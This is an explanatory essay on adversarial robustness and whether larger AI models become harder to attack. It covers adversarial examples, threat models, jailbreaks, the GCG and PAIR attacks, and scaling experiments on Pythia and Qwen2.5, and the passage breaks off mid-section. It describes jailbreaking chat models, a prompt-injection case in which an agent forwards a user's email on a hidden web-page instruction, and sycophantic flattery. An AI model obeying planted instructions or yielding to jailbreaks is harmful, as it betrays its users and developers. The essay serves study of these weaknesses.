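# Adversarial robustness and scale: why larger AI models remain open to attack

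## Adversarial examples and the gap between average and worst-case accuracy

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to give the right output when someone has searched for inputs that make it fail. This search distinguishes it from ordinary reliability. A spam filter that sorts 99 emails in 100 correctly is reliable in the usual sense, but a spammer who rewords a message until it gets through may beat the filter every time. Researchers have worked on the problem for more than twenty years and have not found a dependable defence. Over that time, models became far better at nearly everything else, in large part because developers made them bigger, which raises the question of whether size will also make them robust.

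Most of the research concerns classifiers and language models. A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed list of classes, such as cat or truck for a photograph. It turns the input into numbers, computes a score for each class and picks the class with the highest score. A language model takes a text and computes how likely each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) is. It writes an answer by repeatedly picking a token and adding it to the text. Both are usually neural networks, which perform a long series of simple arithmetic operations using adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. Training adjusts the parameters in small steps to lower the loss, a number that is large when the output is far from the desired one.

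Scale can mean the number of parameters, the amount of training data or the amount of computation spent on training. These often grow together, but not always. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) uses two families of language models in its experiments. The open Pythia models range from 14 million to 12 billion parameters but were all trained on the same 300 billion or so tokens. The Qwen2.5 models go up to 72 billion parameters and were trained on 18 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) applies this rule to Meta's Llama 7B, which has 6.7 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens, and gets about 4 × 10²² arithmetic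 operations.

### From altered images to jailbreaks

The term "adversarial examples" comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took images that a network classified correctly and used an optimisation procedure to search for the smallest change that would make the network misclassify each one. The procedure succeeded for every image they tried, on every network they studied. In one set of pictures, AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled every altered photograph an ostrich, though a person can hardly see the changes.

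This was strange because the same networks coped well with random noise. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added noise so heavy that the digits were hardly readable, and 51% were still classified correctly. The computed changes were roughly a sixteenth as large, yet none of the altered digits were classified correctly. Changes computed for a network with two hidden layers of 200 units also made a network with layers of 100 units misclassify 20.3% of images, whereas larger random noise caused it no errors.

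An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong answer, even though the correct answer has not changed. If the alteration turns a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, the answer "dog" is correct, so the picture is not an adversarial example.

Two well-known kinds of attack exploit the same weakness in language models. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safety training should prevent, such as answering a harmful question it would normally refuse. A prompt injection is a set of instructions hidden in material the model reads, such as a web page or an email, and meant to divert it from its user's task. Howe and colleagues noted in 2025 that even the most advanced models remained vulnerable to both.

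### Two ways of counting errors

Accuracy is the share of test inputs a model gets right. Robust accuracy is the share it gets right when an attacker may alter each input in any way the rules allow. Written side by side for N test inputs:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i)=y_i\big]\qquad \text{robust accuracy}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{\delta\in S}\mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i+\delta)=y_i\big]$$

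Here xᵢ is the i-th input, yᵢ its correct label and f(xᵢ) the class the model picks. The bracket marked **1** equals 1 if the statement inside it is true and 0 if it is false. δ (delta) is an alteration the attacker adds to the input, and S is the set of allowed alterations. The two formulas differ only in the minimum, which is 0 if any alteration in S fools the model. Robust accuracy is therefore still an average over inputs, with each input scored under the worst alteration in S.

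*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) examined an ordinary image classifier that got 94.78% of test images right but had a robust accuracy of 0%. The images came from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The best classifiers reach nearly 100% ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10, but the record robust accuracy that Bartoldson and colleagues reported in 2024 was 74%, even with adversarial training (training on attacked inputs paired with the correct outputs).

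The training problem takes the same shape. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as a minimum over a maximum:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. L is the loss of a model with parameters θ (theta) on the altered input x + δ, whose correct label is y. The attacker solves the inner maximum by choosing the allowed alteration δ that makes this loss as large as possible. 𝔼 averages the result over pairs of input and label drawn from D, the distribution of data the model has to handle. The defender solves the outer minimum by choosing the parameters that make this average of worst cases as small as possible. Ordinary training solves the same problem with δ fixed at zero, so it does not reward a model for withstanding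 attack. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) pointed out in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* that a network with enough units can nevertheless represent a function that resists adversarial examples.

### What the attacker may do

Robust accuracy depends on S. If S had no limits, the attacker could replace the whole image, and every model would have a robust accuracy of zero. A threat model specifies what an attacker may change, what they may know and what resources they may use. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) divide it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities, and argue that without a threat model, a claim of robustness is either impossible to refute or trivially false. They follow an old rule of cryptography that a defence should hold even if the enemy knows exactly how it works. The "white-box" setting, in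 which the attacker has the model's parameters, follows from this rule.

In image research the usual limit is 8/255. A digital photograph stores each pixel as three whole numbers from 0 to 255, for red, green and blue, which researchers rescale to lie between 0 and 1. The attacker may change every value, but none by more than 8 of the original 255 steps, about 3% of the range. In mathematical notation this is ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255, where ‖δ‖∞ is the largest change to any single value. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of robust image classifiers, uses 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs. These limits are meant to be small enough that no allowed change alters the correct label.

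Critics say the 8/255 limit restricts attackers too much in some ways and too little in others. Real attackers can do more than make faint changes to every pixel, such as rotating a picture or putting a sticker on a road sign. Croce and colleagues accept this and call robustness to small changes necessary but not sufficient. Carlini and colleagues think that a model which fails against such a restricted attacker will almost certainly fail against a freer one. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues instead that 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because simple detection algorithms catch nearly all images altered that much. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that about 10% of the altered images in their own tests no longer fit their original labels. By the definition above, those images are not adversarial examples, and a model should not be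 penalized for them. The 8/255 limit is a convention good enough for comparing models, but 100% accuracy under it was probably never the right target.

Nobody has found an equivalent for language models. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that research on attacks against language models is making no real progress. They attribute the lack of an equivalent to what counts as failure. For an image, the correct answer depends on the input, so the attacker has to stay close to the original or that answer may change. A jailbreak has no such original, because a harmful answer is a failure whatever the prompt. Any text is therefore a legitimate attack, and S becomes the set of everything a person could type.

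Success is also harder to define for attacks on language models. A classifier's label is either right or wrong, but whether an answer is harmful is a matter of judgement, and researchers commonly use another language model to judge it. Rando and colleagues complain that many of these judges count any answer that is not a refusal as a successful attack, even if the answer is harmless. A defence can also inflate its score by making the model refuse everything. A robustness figure for a language model therefore depends on the judge and the list of attacks as well as on the model, and two published figures are seldom comparable unless they use the same judge and the same attacks.

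### Why small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues gave the explanation of adversarial examples that is easiest to check by hand. It can be shown with a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the products, and outputs "cat" if the total is above zero and "truck" if it is below. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so it has 3,072 input values. Suppose every weight is either +0.02 or −0.02, and a photograph of a cat gets a score of 1. The score's distance from zero, where the answer flips, is called the margin.

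An attacker who knows the weights moves each of the 3,072 values by 8/255 in whichever direction lowers the score. Each change lowers the score by only 0.02 × 8/255, or about 0.00063, but together the 3,072 changes lower it by 1.93. The score falls from 1 to −0.93, and the model classifies the cat as a truck. Moving each value by 4.2/255, a little over half the allowance, would have been enough.

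If a coin toss instead decides whether each value moves up or down by 8/255, the image looks just as disturbed, but about half of the contributions raise the score and half lower it, so they mostly cancel. The sum of many independent coin-toss steps typically grows with the square root of their number, so the score moves by about √3,072 × 0.00063, or 0.035. To erase a margin of 1, the noise would have to move the score nearly 29 times as far as it typically does, which practically never happens. The attack moves the score about √3,072, or 55, times as far as noise of the same size.

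In general, with d inputs, weights of size m and changes of size ε (epsilon), the attack moves the score by ε × m × d and the noise by about ε × m × √d. Everything except √d cancels in the ratio, so it depends neither on the weights nor on how much the attacker may change. More inputs make it worse:

| Input | Number of values | Worst-case shift | Typical random shift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
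| MNIST digit | 784 | 0.49 | 0.018 | 28 |
| CIFAR-10 photograph | 3,072 | 1.93 | 0.035 | 55 |
| ImageNet photograph (224 × 224) | 150,528 | 94 | 0.24 | 388 |

All three rows use weights of 0.02 and changes of 8/255. A real classifier for large images would have smaller weights, which would shrink both shifts without changing their ratio. With a margin of 1, the small digit is still classified correctly after either the attack or the noise, but the two photographs only after the noise.

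Testing a model on noisy inputs is therefore almost useless for measuring its robustness to attacks, and training on noisy inputs gives almost no protection. On MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues found that an undefended network misclassified 89.4% of images altered by their quick attack, which applies the recipe above to a network by following the slope of the loss. Networks trained with random noise of the same maximum size still misclassified 86.2% and 90.4%.

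### Does the arithmetic carry over to real networks?

A deep network is not a weighted sum, so the argument might hold only for the toy model, but part of it can be proved more generally. In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) showed that to flip a linear classifier's answer, a random change must be about √d times as long as the shortest change that would flip it. The result also holds for nonlinear classifiers if the boundary between two classes does not bend too sharply, and their estimates very closely matched the behaviour of the deep networks they tested.

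An attacker can succeed without anything close to full control of the input. An attacker who can combine only m randomly chosen directions out of d needs a change √(d/m) times as large as the smallest change that would work with full control. With a random 1% of the directions, that is ten times the minimum, which may still be too faint to see on a complicated image.

Other results concern randomly initialised networks that have not yet been trained. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that for many standard designs the vulnerability of such a network grows as √d, where d is the input dimension, regardless of the network's layout. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, proved a similar result for convolutional networks, the type long standard for images. They showed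 that a random one has, with high probability, an adversarial example at a distance of about 1/√d of the input's own length, up to a constant factor, which is essentially as near as possible. A single step along the gradient reaches it. The proof needs a fixed number of layers and does not cover ReLU, the most common activation function (the nonlinear step between layers), though Daniely and Mehalel expect the result to hold there too. Proofs about random networks do not settle how trained ones behave, but they do show that a network can be fragile before it has learned anything.

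*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) presents serious evidence against the linear explanation. Many networks divide input space into regions and compute an exactly linear function within each, with a different function across each border. If Goodfellow and colleagues were strictly right, an image and its adversarial version should lie in the same region. The paper found them in different regions, with many more borders along the attack direction than along a random one. This refutes the claim that networks are linear in the neighbourhood of an image. I do not think it affects the √d gap, though, because the result of Fawzi and colleagues only requires the boundary between classes to be nearly flat at the scale of the attack, and a surface made of many small facets can be nearly flat. Why the boundary runs so close to ordinary images is a separate question, and one rival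 account attributes it to the features that networks learn from their data.

The ratio depends on d, the number of input values, and not on the number of parameters. If a developer multiplies a model's parameters by a hundred but keeps the images at 3,072 values, the factor stays at 55. Larger models might still be more robust if they keep ordinary images further from the boundary, but the geometry gives no reason to expect that they do.

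### Why measured robustness is an upper bound

Testing a classifier on randomly drawn inputs gives an easy estimate of its ordinary accuracy. If its true accuracy is 95%, a test on 10,000 images will typically be off by about 0.2 percentage points, as often too high as too low, and more images shrink the error. No similar method works for the worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, whereas an attacker deliberately searches for it.

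Finding the exact minimum in the formula for robust accuracy requires checking every alteration in S, which is infeasible for real networks. Croce and colleagues note that the computation is NP-hard (in practice, hopeless as the problem grows) even for networks with a single layer. So researchers run attacks and count the inputs that survive. Any input that an attack defeats is not robust, but one that survives may only have faced an attack too weak to find the alteration that works. The measured figure is therefore an upper bound on the true one, and a better attack can lower it. Certification methods, which prove that no allowed alteration can change the answer, give a lower bound, often far below the true figure.

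This error has been large in practice. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four attacks into a package called AutoAttack and tested it on more than 50 models from 35 published papers. Robust accuracy was lower than reported in all cases but one, and for 13 models it was lower by more than 10%. Some of the defences turned out to be broken. One cause of the inflated results was rounding. The standard attack follows the slope of the loss, and when a model is very confident, the computer rounds that slope to zero and the attack fails. Dividing the model's scores by a constant, which changes none of its answers, restored the slope, and the measured robustness dropped.

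How loose the bound is depends on how hard people have searched for attacks. For image models under the 8/255 limit, Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack from 100,000 random points around the same image and kept reaching nearly the same loss, which suggests that attacks of this kind seldom miss something much worse. The evidence for language models is less reassuring, since Rando and colleagues reported that people writing prompts by hand still found worse failures than automated searches did. Low measured robustness is therefore solid evidence of weakness, while high measured robustness partly reflects how much effort went into the attack.

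### Separating robustness from ability

Robust accuracy has another drawback for comparing models of different sizes, because it counts every input the model gets wrong, including those it would get wrong without an attack. Suppose a large model gets 90 of 100 inputs right and an attack flips 60 of those, while a small model gets 60 right and the attack flips 30. Both have a robust accuracy of 30%, but the attack flipped two thirds of the large model's correct answers and only half of the small model's.

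The attack success rate isolates the second effect. It is the share of inputs a model handles correctly before an attack that it gets wrong afterward. In the example, it is 67% for the large model and 50% for the small one. Robust accuracy equals ordinary accuracy times one minus the attack success rate. Carlini and colleagues observe that papers differ on whether they exclude inputs the model got wrong before the attack, which is one more reason to check definitions before comparing numbers.

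Howe and colleagues leave out inputs that a model gets wrong before any attack, because a mistake on an attacked input could otherwise reflect a lack of ability as easily as a lack of robustness. On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful questions that a model should refuse, the smallest Qwen2.5 model they used (0.5 billion parameters) refused about 56% before any attack and the largest (14 billion) about 98%. Had they counted every question, the small model would have started about 42 points behind.

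Excluding the inputs a model gets wrong before any attack means that a weak model is attacked only on inputs that were easy enough for it, so two models of very different ability are tested on different questions. Howe and colleagues deal with this mainly by choosing tasks that even small models do well. On spam detection, for instance, their smallest model, with 7.6 million parameters, was right at least 98% of the time before any attack, so models more than a thousand times apart in size are attacked on almost the same emails.

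## Why robustness is said to break the division into competence and motivation

Researchers who study AI safety often divide a system's failures into those of competence, where it was unable to do the right thing, and those of motivation, where it was not trying to. A bookkeeper might pay the wrong person because two names look alike, or because that person is a cousin, and better training would fix only the first problem. Adversarial examples fit poorly with the expectation one might draw from this division, that failures of competence will fade without special effort as models become more able, leaving motivation as the main worry. They look like failures of competence, yet they have persisted through more than a decade of growth in models.

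### Trying and being able

The usual reference is *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. It calls an AI system aligned with its operator if the system is trying to do what the operator wants. Christiano compares such a system to a well-meaning human assistant, who may misunderstand an instruction or miss a side effect and still be aligned. Suppose the assistant believes that the operator likes apples and goes out to buy some, but the operator prefers oranges. Christiano counts this as aligned behaviour, because the assistant was trying to get what the operator wanted and was wrong only about the fruit. Knowing more would make the assistant better at the job but not more aligned. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, he called alignment in this sense "intent alignment".

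A property is competence-like if its failures happen because the model does not know or cannot do something, and motivation-like if they happen because the model is not aiming at what its developers want.

Christiano himself pointed out that it is unclear what a "motive" is in an AI system. It cannot be inferred simply from what training optimised. Evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, but it would be wrong to conclude that people try to maximise their number of descendants. He added that the question may have no meaning for very weak systems, since an assistant that cannot recognise its operator is neither aligned nor misaligned. The question arguably has no meaning for an image classifier either.

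Later writers separated misalignment from other failures in different ways. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) collects several definitions, some of which locate misalignment in a system's goals and others in behaviour that results from bad goals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society, without specifying where that propensity comes from. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind call a failure misalignment if the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, and a mistake if it does not know it is causing harm. Their example of a mistake is an AI agent that runs a power grid and burns out a transmission line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance. However,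 they use "knowingly" broadly enough to include biases that a model has learned as a kind of instinct.

None of these definitions helps much with an actual model, whose intentions nobody can look up. OpenAI's researchers tried to get around this with a behavioural test in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), their paper on Codex, an early model for writing computer programs. They call a model misaligned if it produces one output where the user would prefer another, and two further conditions hold:

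- The model is capable of producing the preferred output.
- The model is capable of telling apart the situations in which the user wants one output from those in which the user wants the other.

A model also counts as capable if a better prompt, or fine-tuning on far less data than its original training used, would bring out a hidden ability.

The researchers then gave Codex models 158 programming problems, each preceded by three solved examples. When the examples contained subtle bugs, the models wrote worse code than when the examples were correct, and the gap grew with model size. Instructing the models to write correct code regardless helped only a little. Since the models could evidently write better code, the researchers concluded that they had found misalignment. But they also considered that the buggy examples might be so unlike the training data that they threw the models off. In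 that case, the models would not really be capable of writing good code after such a prompt, and the failure would be one of robustness. The researchers thought this unlikely because Codex's training data was full of similar bugs. Their reasoning treats robustness failures as a form of inability.

### A forecast built on the distinction

The forecasting rule is that competence failures shrink as models grow, while motivation failures need not. This is a reconstruction of an informal expectation that none of these writers states in full, though several come close. The Codex researchers say they studied alignment to find problems that will not improve, or may even get worse, as models become more capable. Shah and colleagues list better capabilities among their four main remedies for mistakes, but not as a remedy for misalignment. An example of the rule applied to robustness comes from *AI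 Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), which reports that the safety community often assumed adversarial robustness would solve itself as systems became more capable and general.

The rule's claim about motivation is deliberately weak. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) called the evidence mixed on whether badly specified goals become easier or harder to deal with as systems improve. Reliable feedback is harder to give on complicated tasks, and more capable systems sometimes get better at exploiting it, but researchers are also building better tools for giving feedback.

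The rule can be checked against *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), which ranked 26 chat models by general ability and by their scores on various safety tests, where higher always meant safer. It measured how closely the rankings agreed, from 100% for the same order to −100% for the reverse. On a test of whether models recognise ordinary moral considerations, the agreement was 82.2%. On a test of sycophancy, the habit of repeating back whatever answer the user prefers, it was −66.8%, so the abler models tended to flatter more. This is roughly what we would expect from the rule, since knowledge of ethics is an ability and flattery is closer to a motive.

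Ren and colleagues nevertheless warn against relying on such verbal distinctions. Questions about common misconceptions used to be a standard example of a task on which larger models do worse, and *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (Howe, Zając and colleagues, 2024) still cites them that way. On a benchmark of 817 such questions, however, Ren and colleagues found that scores had a correlation with general ability of 81.2% among chat models and 69.7% among models without chat training. Classifying the repetition of popular myths as a failure of motivation would therefore have led to the wrong forecast for those models. The rule is a decent first guess, but its success depends on putting each failure in the right group beforehand.

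### The argument from adversarial examples

The argument that robustness breaks the division goes like this:

1. Competence failures shrink with scale by default, meaning without anyone working on them in particular.
2. Errors on adversarial examples are competence failures, since a classifier has no motive to err.
3. Errors on adversarial examples do not reliably shrink with scale.
4. So either the forecasting rule is false, or competence and motivation do not cover every kind of failure.

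The first three statements cannot all be true, because the first two together imply that errors on adversarial examples shrink with scale. The conclusion contains an "or" because people arrive at premise 2 by elimination. They don't usually identify the ability that a fooled classifier lacks. Instead, they reason that a program that sorts photographs into ten classes cannot want to get them wrong, so it must be unable to get them right. This argument works only if there are just two kinds of failure. If there is a third, premise 2 loses its support and the rule may still hold for everything else.

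Premise 3 concerns models that have not been trained against attacks. Among these, Howe, Zając and colleagues found that larger language models tended to be more robust as classifiers, but that the effect was weak and noisy.

Go is a clearer case than images because training rewards exactly what the developers want, which is to beat an opponent who is trying to win. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* describes an attack on KataGo, a program that plays better than any human. The attackers trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of the program. KataGo may well lack some ability, since it is known to misjudge positions that require careful counting. If so, competence is a collection of separate skills, and a system can be superhuman overall but have a weakness that goes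 unnoticed until someone looks for it.

### Ways to answer it

One can deny premise 3 and say that the errors will shrink once models are capable enough. In one version of this view, which *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* calls plausible but very uncertain, current systems have only a facsimile of intelligence, and truly intelligent ones will be robust. A steady fall in the attack success rate of undefended models over several tenfold increases in size, even as attackers put in more effort, would support this reply. The speed of the fall also matters. If each tenfold increase in parameters cut the attack success rate by a tenth of its value, from 90% to 81% and then to 73%, getting it below 9% would take 22 tenfold increases. A defender of this reply also needs to say in advance how capable a model must be, because otherwise any failure can be explained by saying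 that models are not yet capable enough. KataGo rules out superhuman skill at a single task as the threshold, which leaves generality as the more promising candidate.

One can instead deny premise 2 and say that the model has the ability but never had a reason to use it. By the Codex researchers' idea of hidden ability, if a little extra training makes a model robust, the ability was probably there already. Howe, Zając and colleagues started with 2,000 ordinary examples and added 200 attacked ones in each round of training. After ten rounds, the larger models were much harder to fool, though they had trained on at most 2,000 attacked examples. That is very little compared with the roughly 300 billion tokens of their original training, so the result favours hidden ability.

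That result is not decisive, though, because the attacks all added ten tokens to the end of a text. The researchers suggest that the larger models may have learned during training to ignore a suspicious ending, which would be a new skill rather than an ability they already had. The evidence from images leans the other way, since even the best adversarially trained classifiers still fail on about a quarter of attacked CIFAR-10 photographs. If denying premise 2 means attributing these failures to motivation, then a fooled spam filter would, oddly, belong in the same category as a model that deceives its developers. A more natural version attributes the failure to the specification, meaning the data, labels and loss function that define the model's task.

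The simplest repair is to restrict premise 1 to abilities that training rewards. Ordinary training does not reward a model for withstanding attacks, so it does not push larger models to get better at it. This reply would gain support if robustness improved with size in models trained on attacks and barely changed with size in other models. But predicting the next word indirectly rewards a very wide range of abilities, so it is hard to list in advance which ones it leaves out. The restriction then risks becoming an excuse, because if people call an ability unrewarded only after seeing that it did not improve, the premise no longer predicts anything.

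The remaining option is to add a category for worst-case properties, those judged by the worst input anyone can find. Evidence would favour this option if failures with quite different causes behaved alike under attack. If spam filters, Go programs and chatbots that should refuse harmful requests all improve slowly with size when someone searches for their failures, then knowing that a property is a worst-case one predicts more than knowing whether the failure came from a lack of ability or from the wrong aim.

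A separate category for robustness may only restate the restriction of premise 1, because ordinary training ignores worst cases. Abilities that training ignores but that show up on average inputs can help settle this. If those abilities also stall as models grow, it is better to divide abilities by whether training rewards them. If they improve and only worst-case performance lags, the separate category is useful.

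### Three cases to sort

Suppose a vandal puts stickers on a stop sign and a car's classifier reads it as a speed limit. This fits easily in the competence group, because the classifier has no aim that conflicts with the driver's and does not know that it is looking at a stop sign. Shah and colleagues expect ordinary safety engineering, such as testing, to reduce mistakes drastically because a mistake involves no adversary. That reasoning fails here, because the vandal is an adversary who can look for an arrangement of stickers that the tests missed. Shah and colleagues put adversarial users under "misuse" and adversarial AIs under "misalignment", but the vandal is neither. They do say that their areas of risk are not exhaustive.

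A chatbot may refuse a harmful request but answer it once the user rewords it. The Codex test does not count this as misalignment, because the test concerns what the user prefers and this user got it. The test works better with the developer's preferences in place of the user's, but the verdict then depends on whether the chatbot can tell that the reworded request is harmful. It can evidently refuse, since it refused the plain version. One could check whether it recognizes the harm by asking it in a separate conversation. If it does, it had the ability to refuse and did not use it, which is a failure of motivation. If it does not, the failure is one of competence. The answer may change from one wording to the next, so a single count of successful jailbreaks probably mixes both.

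*Jailbroken* (2023) offers two explanations for such failures, and only one of them fits the forecasting rule. In the first, a model's training to continue text and follow instructions conflicts with its training to be safe. This resembles a motivation failure, and *Jailbroken* argues that scaling up will not resolve it, which the rule allows for. In the second, the request comes in a form, such as encoded text, that the model learned to read in its broad original training but that its safety training never covered. This resembles a competence failure, a gap in what the model has learned about refusing. Under the rule, the gap should shrink as models grow, but according to *Jailbroken*, scale may make it worse, because a larger model can read more unusual forms and safety training may not keep up.

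An agent that obeys text in a web page is even harder to classify. Suppose a user asks it to summarise some pages, one of which contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's email, and the agent forwards it. On one reading, the agent mistook the instruction for the user's own. It was trying to do what the user wanted but was wrong about what that was, like the assistant who bought apples, so it counts as aligned but mistaken under Christiano's definition. On another reading, it never aimed to serve the user. It follows whatever instructions appear in its input, which in ordinary use happen to be the user's.

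Those two agents would behave identically on every page without a planted instruction, so they could not be told apart in ordinary use. Someone could ask the agent which instructions came from the user. If it answers correctly and still forwards the email, the Codex test points to misalignment. If it cannot answer, the failure is one of competence, and a larger model should do better. But a larger model may also be better at carrying out any instruction, including the planted one, so even a correct diagnosis would not show whether the attack works more or less often as models grow.

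## What larger models gain without adversarial training

The third premise of that argument is that errors on adversarial examples do not reliably shrink with scale. A fair test of this premise needs a series of models that differ in little besides size, none of them trained against attacks. Few such series exist, because developers usually change the data and the training recipe along with the size, and they give most chatbots safety training, which is itself a defence.

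The Pythia models come closest, because they all learned from the same text. Howe and colleagues turned them into classifiers by replacing the last layer, which scores every possible next token, with one that scores only the possible labels. This change reduced the smallest model from 14 million parameters to 7.6 million. They then trained each model for three passes over 20,000 examples of its task, none of which had been attacked.

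### Six tasks and a 1,500-fold range of sizes

Each task has two possible answers, so guessing would be right about half the time. The accuracies below are the lowest the researchers recorded before any attack.

| Task | What the model decides | Accuracy at 7.6 million parameters | Accuracy at 11.6 billion parameters | Attack steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | Whether an email is spam | 98.0% | 99.0% | 10 |
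| IMDB | Whether a film review is positive | 86.1% | 95.5% | 10 |
| PasswordMatch | Whether two passwords are the same | 99.5% | 99.5% | 10 |
| WordLength | Which of two words is longer | 87.6% | 96.0% | 2 |
| Helpful | Which of two chatbot conversations is more helpful | 60.9% | 60.9% | 2 |
| Harmless | Which of two chatbot conversations is more harmless | 59.4% | 68.8% | 2 |

The main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), adds ten tokens to the end of a text. At each step, it uses the gradient of the loss to shortlist replacements for those tokens, tries 128 of them and keeps the best. It needs access to the model's parameters and computes a new ending for each text. The researchers designed PasswordMatch and WordLength so that the added tokens could not change the correct answer, and for the other tasks they checked this by reading a random sample.

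The last column of the table differs between tasks because Howe and colleagues chose an attack strength for each task that would succeed only some of the time. An attack that always or never succeeds cannot show any difference between a small model and a large one. The attack success rates can therefore be compared between model sizes on the same task, but not between tasks. On Helpful, where both the smallest and the largest model barely beat guessing, two steps were probably enough because even the correct answers were close calls.

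The results went in different directions:

- On IMDB, the attack flipped almost every review that the smallest model had classified correctly, but under 20% for the largest.
- On Spam, going from 123.7 million to 6.7 billion parameters, a 54-fold increase, made the attack succeed more often.
- On WordLength, size made no visible difference.

Howe and colleagues found that larger Pythia models were often more robust than smaller ones, but not consistently across tasks. Two other attacks gave similar results. One, BEAST, builds its ending token by token and does not need the attacked model's parameters. The other tries 1,280 random endings, as many texts as GCG tries in ten steps.

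The contrast between IMDB and WordLength suggests that getting better at a task does not by itself make a model more robust. From the smallest model to the largest, the error rate without an attack fell by about two thirds on both tasks, from 13.9% to 4.5% on IMDB and from 12.4% to 4.0% on WordLength. Yet the larger models were much more robust on one task and no more robust on the other.

It is unclear why the tasks differ. A film review usually contains many words that indicate the same sentiment, and a larger model may be better at combining them. A comparison of two words lacks this extra evidence. However, the trend reversed on Spam, even though emails are also long.

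Even on IMDB, robustness improves slowly with model size. The models span a little more than three tenfold increases in size. If the attack success rate fell from 100% to 20% over that range, each tenfold increase cut it to about 60% of its previous value. At that pace, getting from 20% to 1% would take about six more tenfold increases, or a model with around ten thousand trillion parameters. The starting and finishing rates are approximate and the pace may not hold, so this is a rough guide to the size of the effect, not a forecast.

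The 20% also depends on the attacker stopping after ten steps. Howe and colleagues found that success rose smoothly as they let the attacks run longer, whatever the size of the model. Attacks on larger Pythia models consistently needed more steps to reach a given success rate, but attacks on Qwen2.5 classifiers needed about the same number of steps at every size.

### The Qwen2.5 classifiers

The Qwen2.5 results are weaker overall. Howe and colleagues tested these models at sizes from 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on four of the six tasks. Size seemed to help somewhat on IMDB and Harmless, but not obviously on Helpful. It did not seem to help on Spam, where neither family gained reliably from size.

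The Qwen2.5 models span a 28-fold range of sizes, which leaves less room for a trend than Pythia's 1,500-fold range and explains part of the difference. The researchers suspect that the training data matters as well. Qwen2.5 learned from far more text than Pythia, and larger models wrote much of it. A small Qwen2.5 model may therefore have picked up some of what would otherwise have come only with size. If so, more training data can partly substitute for more parameters, and comparing parameter counts alone understates the effect of scale. Nobody can check this directly, because the developers did not release the data.

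### Why chat models are a poor test

One experiment by Howe and colleagues did show a steady gain. They attacked the chat versions of Qwen2.5 with harmful questions from StrongREJECT and counted only the questions that a model had refused before the attack. Each model was harder to break than the next smaller one.

But the chat versions have had safety training, and larger models learn more from each attacked example. The steady gain probably reflects how much each model learned from that training, so it is weak evidence of what size does alone. The small models were also an odd comparison group, because only the 3, 7 and 14 billion parameter models refused more than 90% of the questions to begin with.

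Older evidence has the same problem. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli and colleagues (2022) studied red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. According to Howe and colleagues, the study found a weak correlation between model size and resistance, but it covered only three sizes. With so few sizes, one unusual model can create or hide a trend.

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) shows how much training matters at a fixed size. The paper compares four versions of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, saved at successive stages of its training. GCG had ten steps to get answers to 200 harmful requests from each version. It succeeded on 100% of the requests against the base model, which had not yet been trained to behave as an assistant, and on 31% after training on example conversations. The success rate rose to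 52% and 54% after two later stages of training, which were supposed to improve the model further.

Safety training can even make a model more vulnerable to a particular attack. GCG succeeded on 36% of requests against a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and on 67% against a version with additional safety training. Ehghaghi and colleagues attribute the increase to the kind of attack the extra training covered, which was harmful prompts in ordinary language rather than the near-nonsense strings that GCG produces. Training alone can therefore change the success rate by tens of percentage points in either direction, so comparing chat models of different sizes cannot isolate the effect of size unless training affects them all equally.

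### Protection against expensive attacks

Ehghaghi and colleagues also compared three sizes of the Qwen2.5 chat models, which share a training method. They used GCG and two attacks that need less computation. In PAIR, a second language model repeatedly rewrites the harmful request. JailBroken puts the request into one of eight ready-made disguises from the study of the same name discussed earlier.

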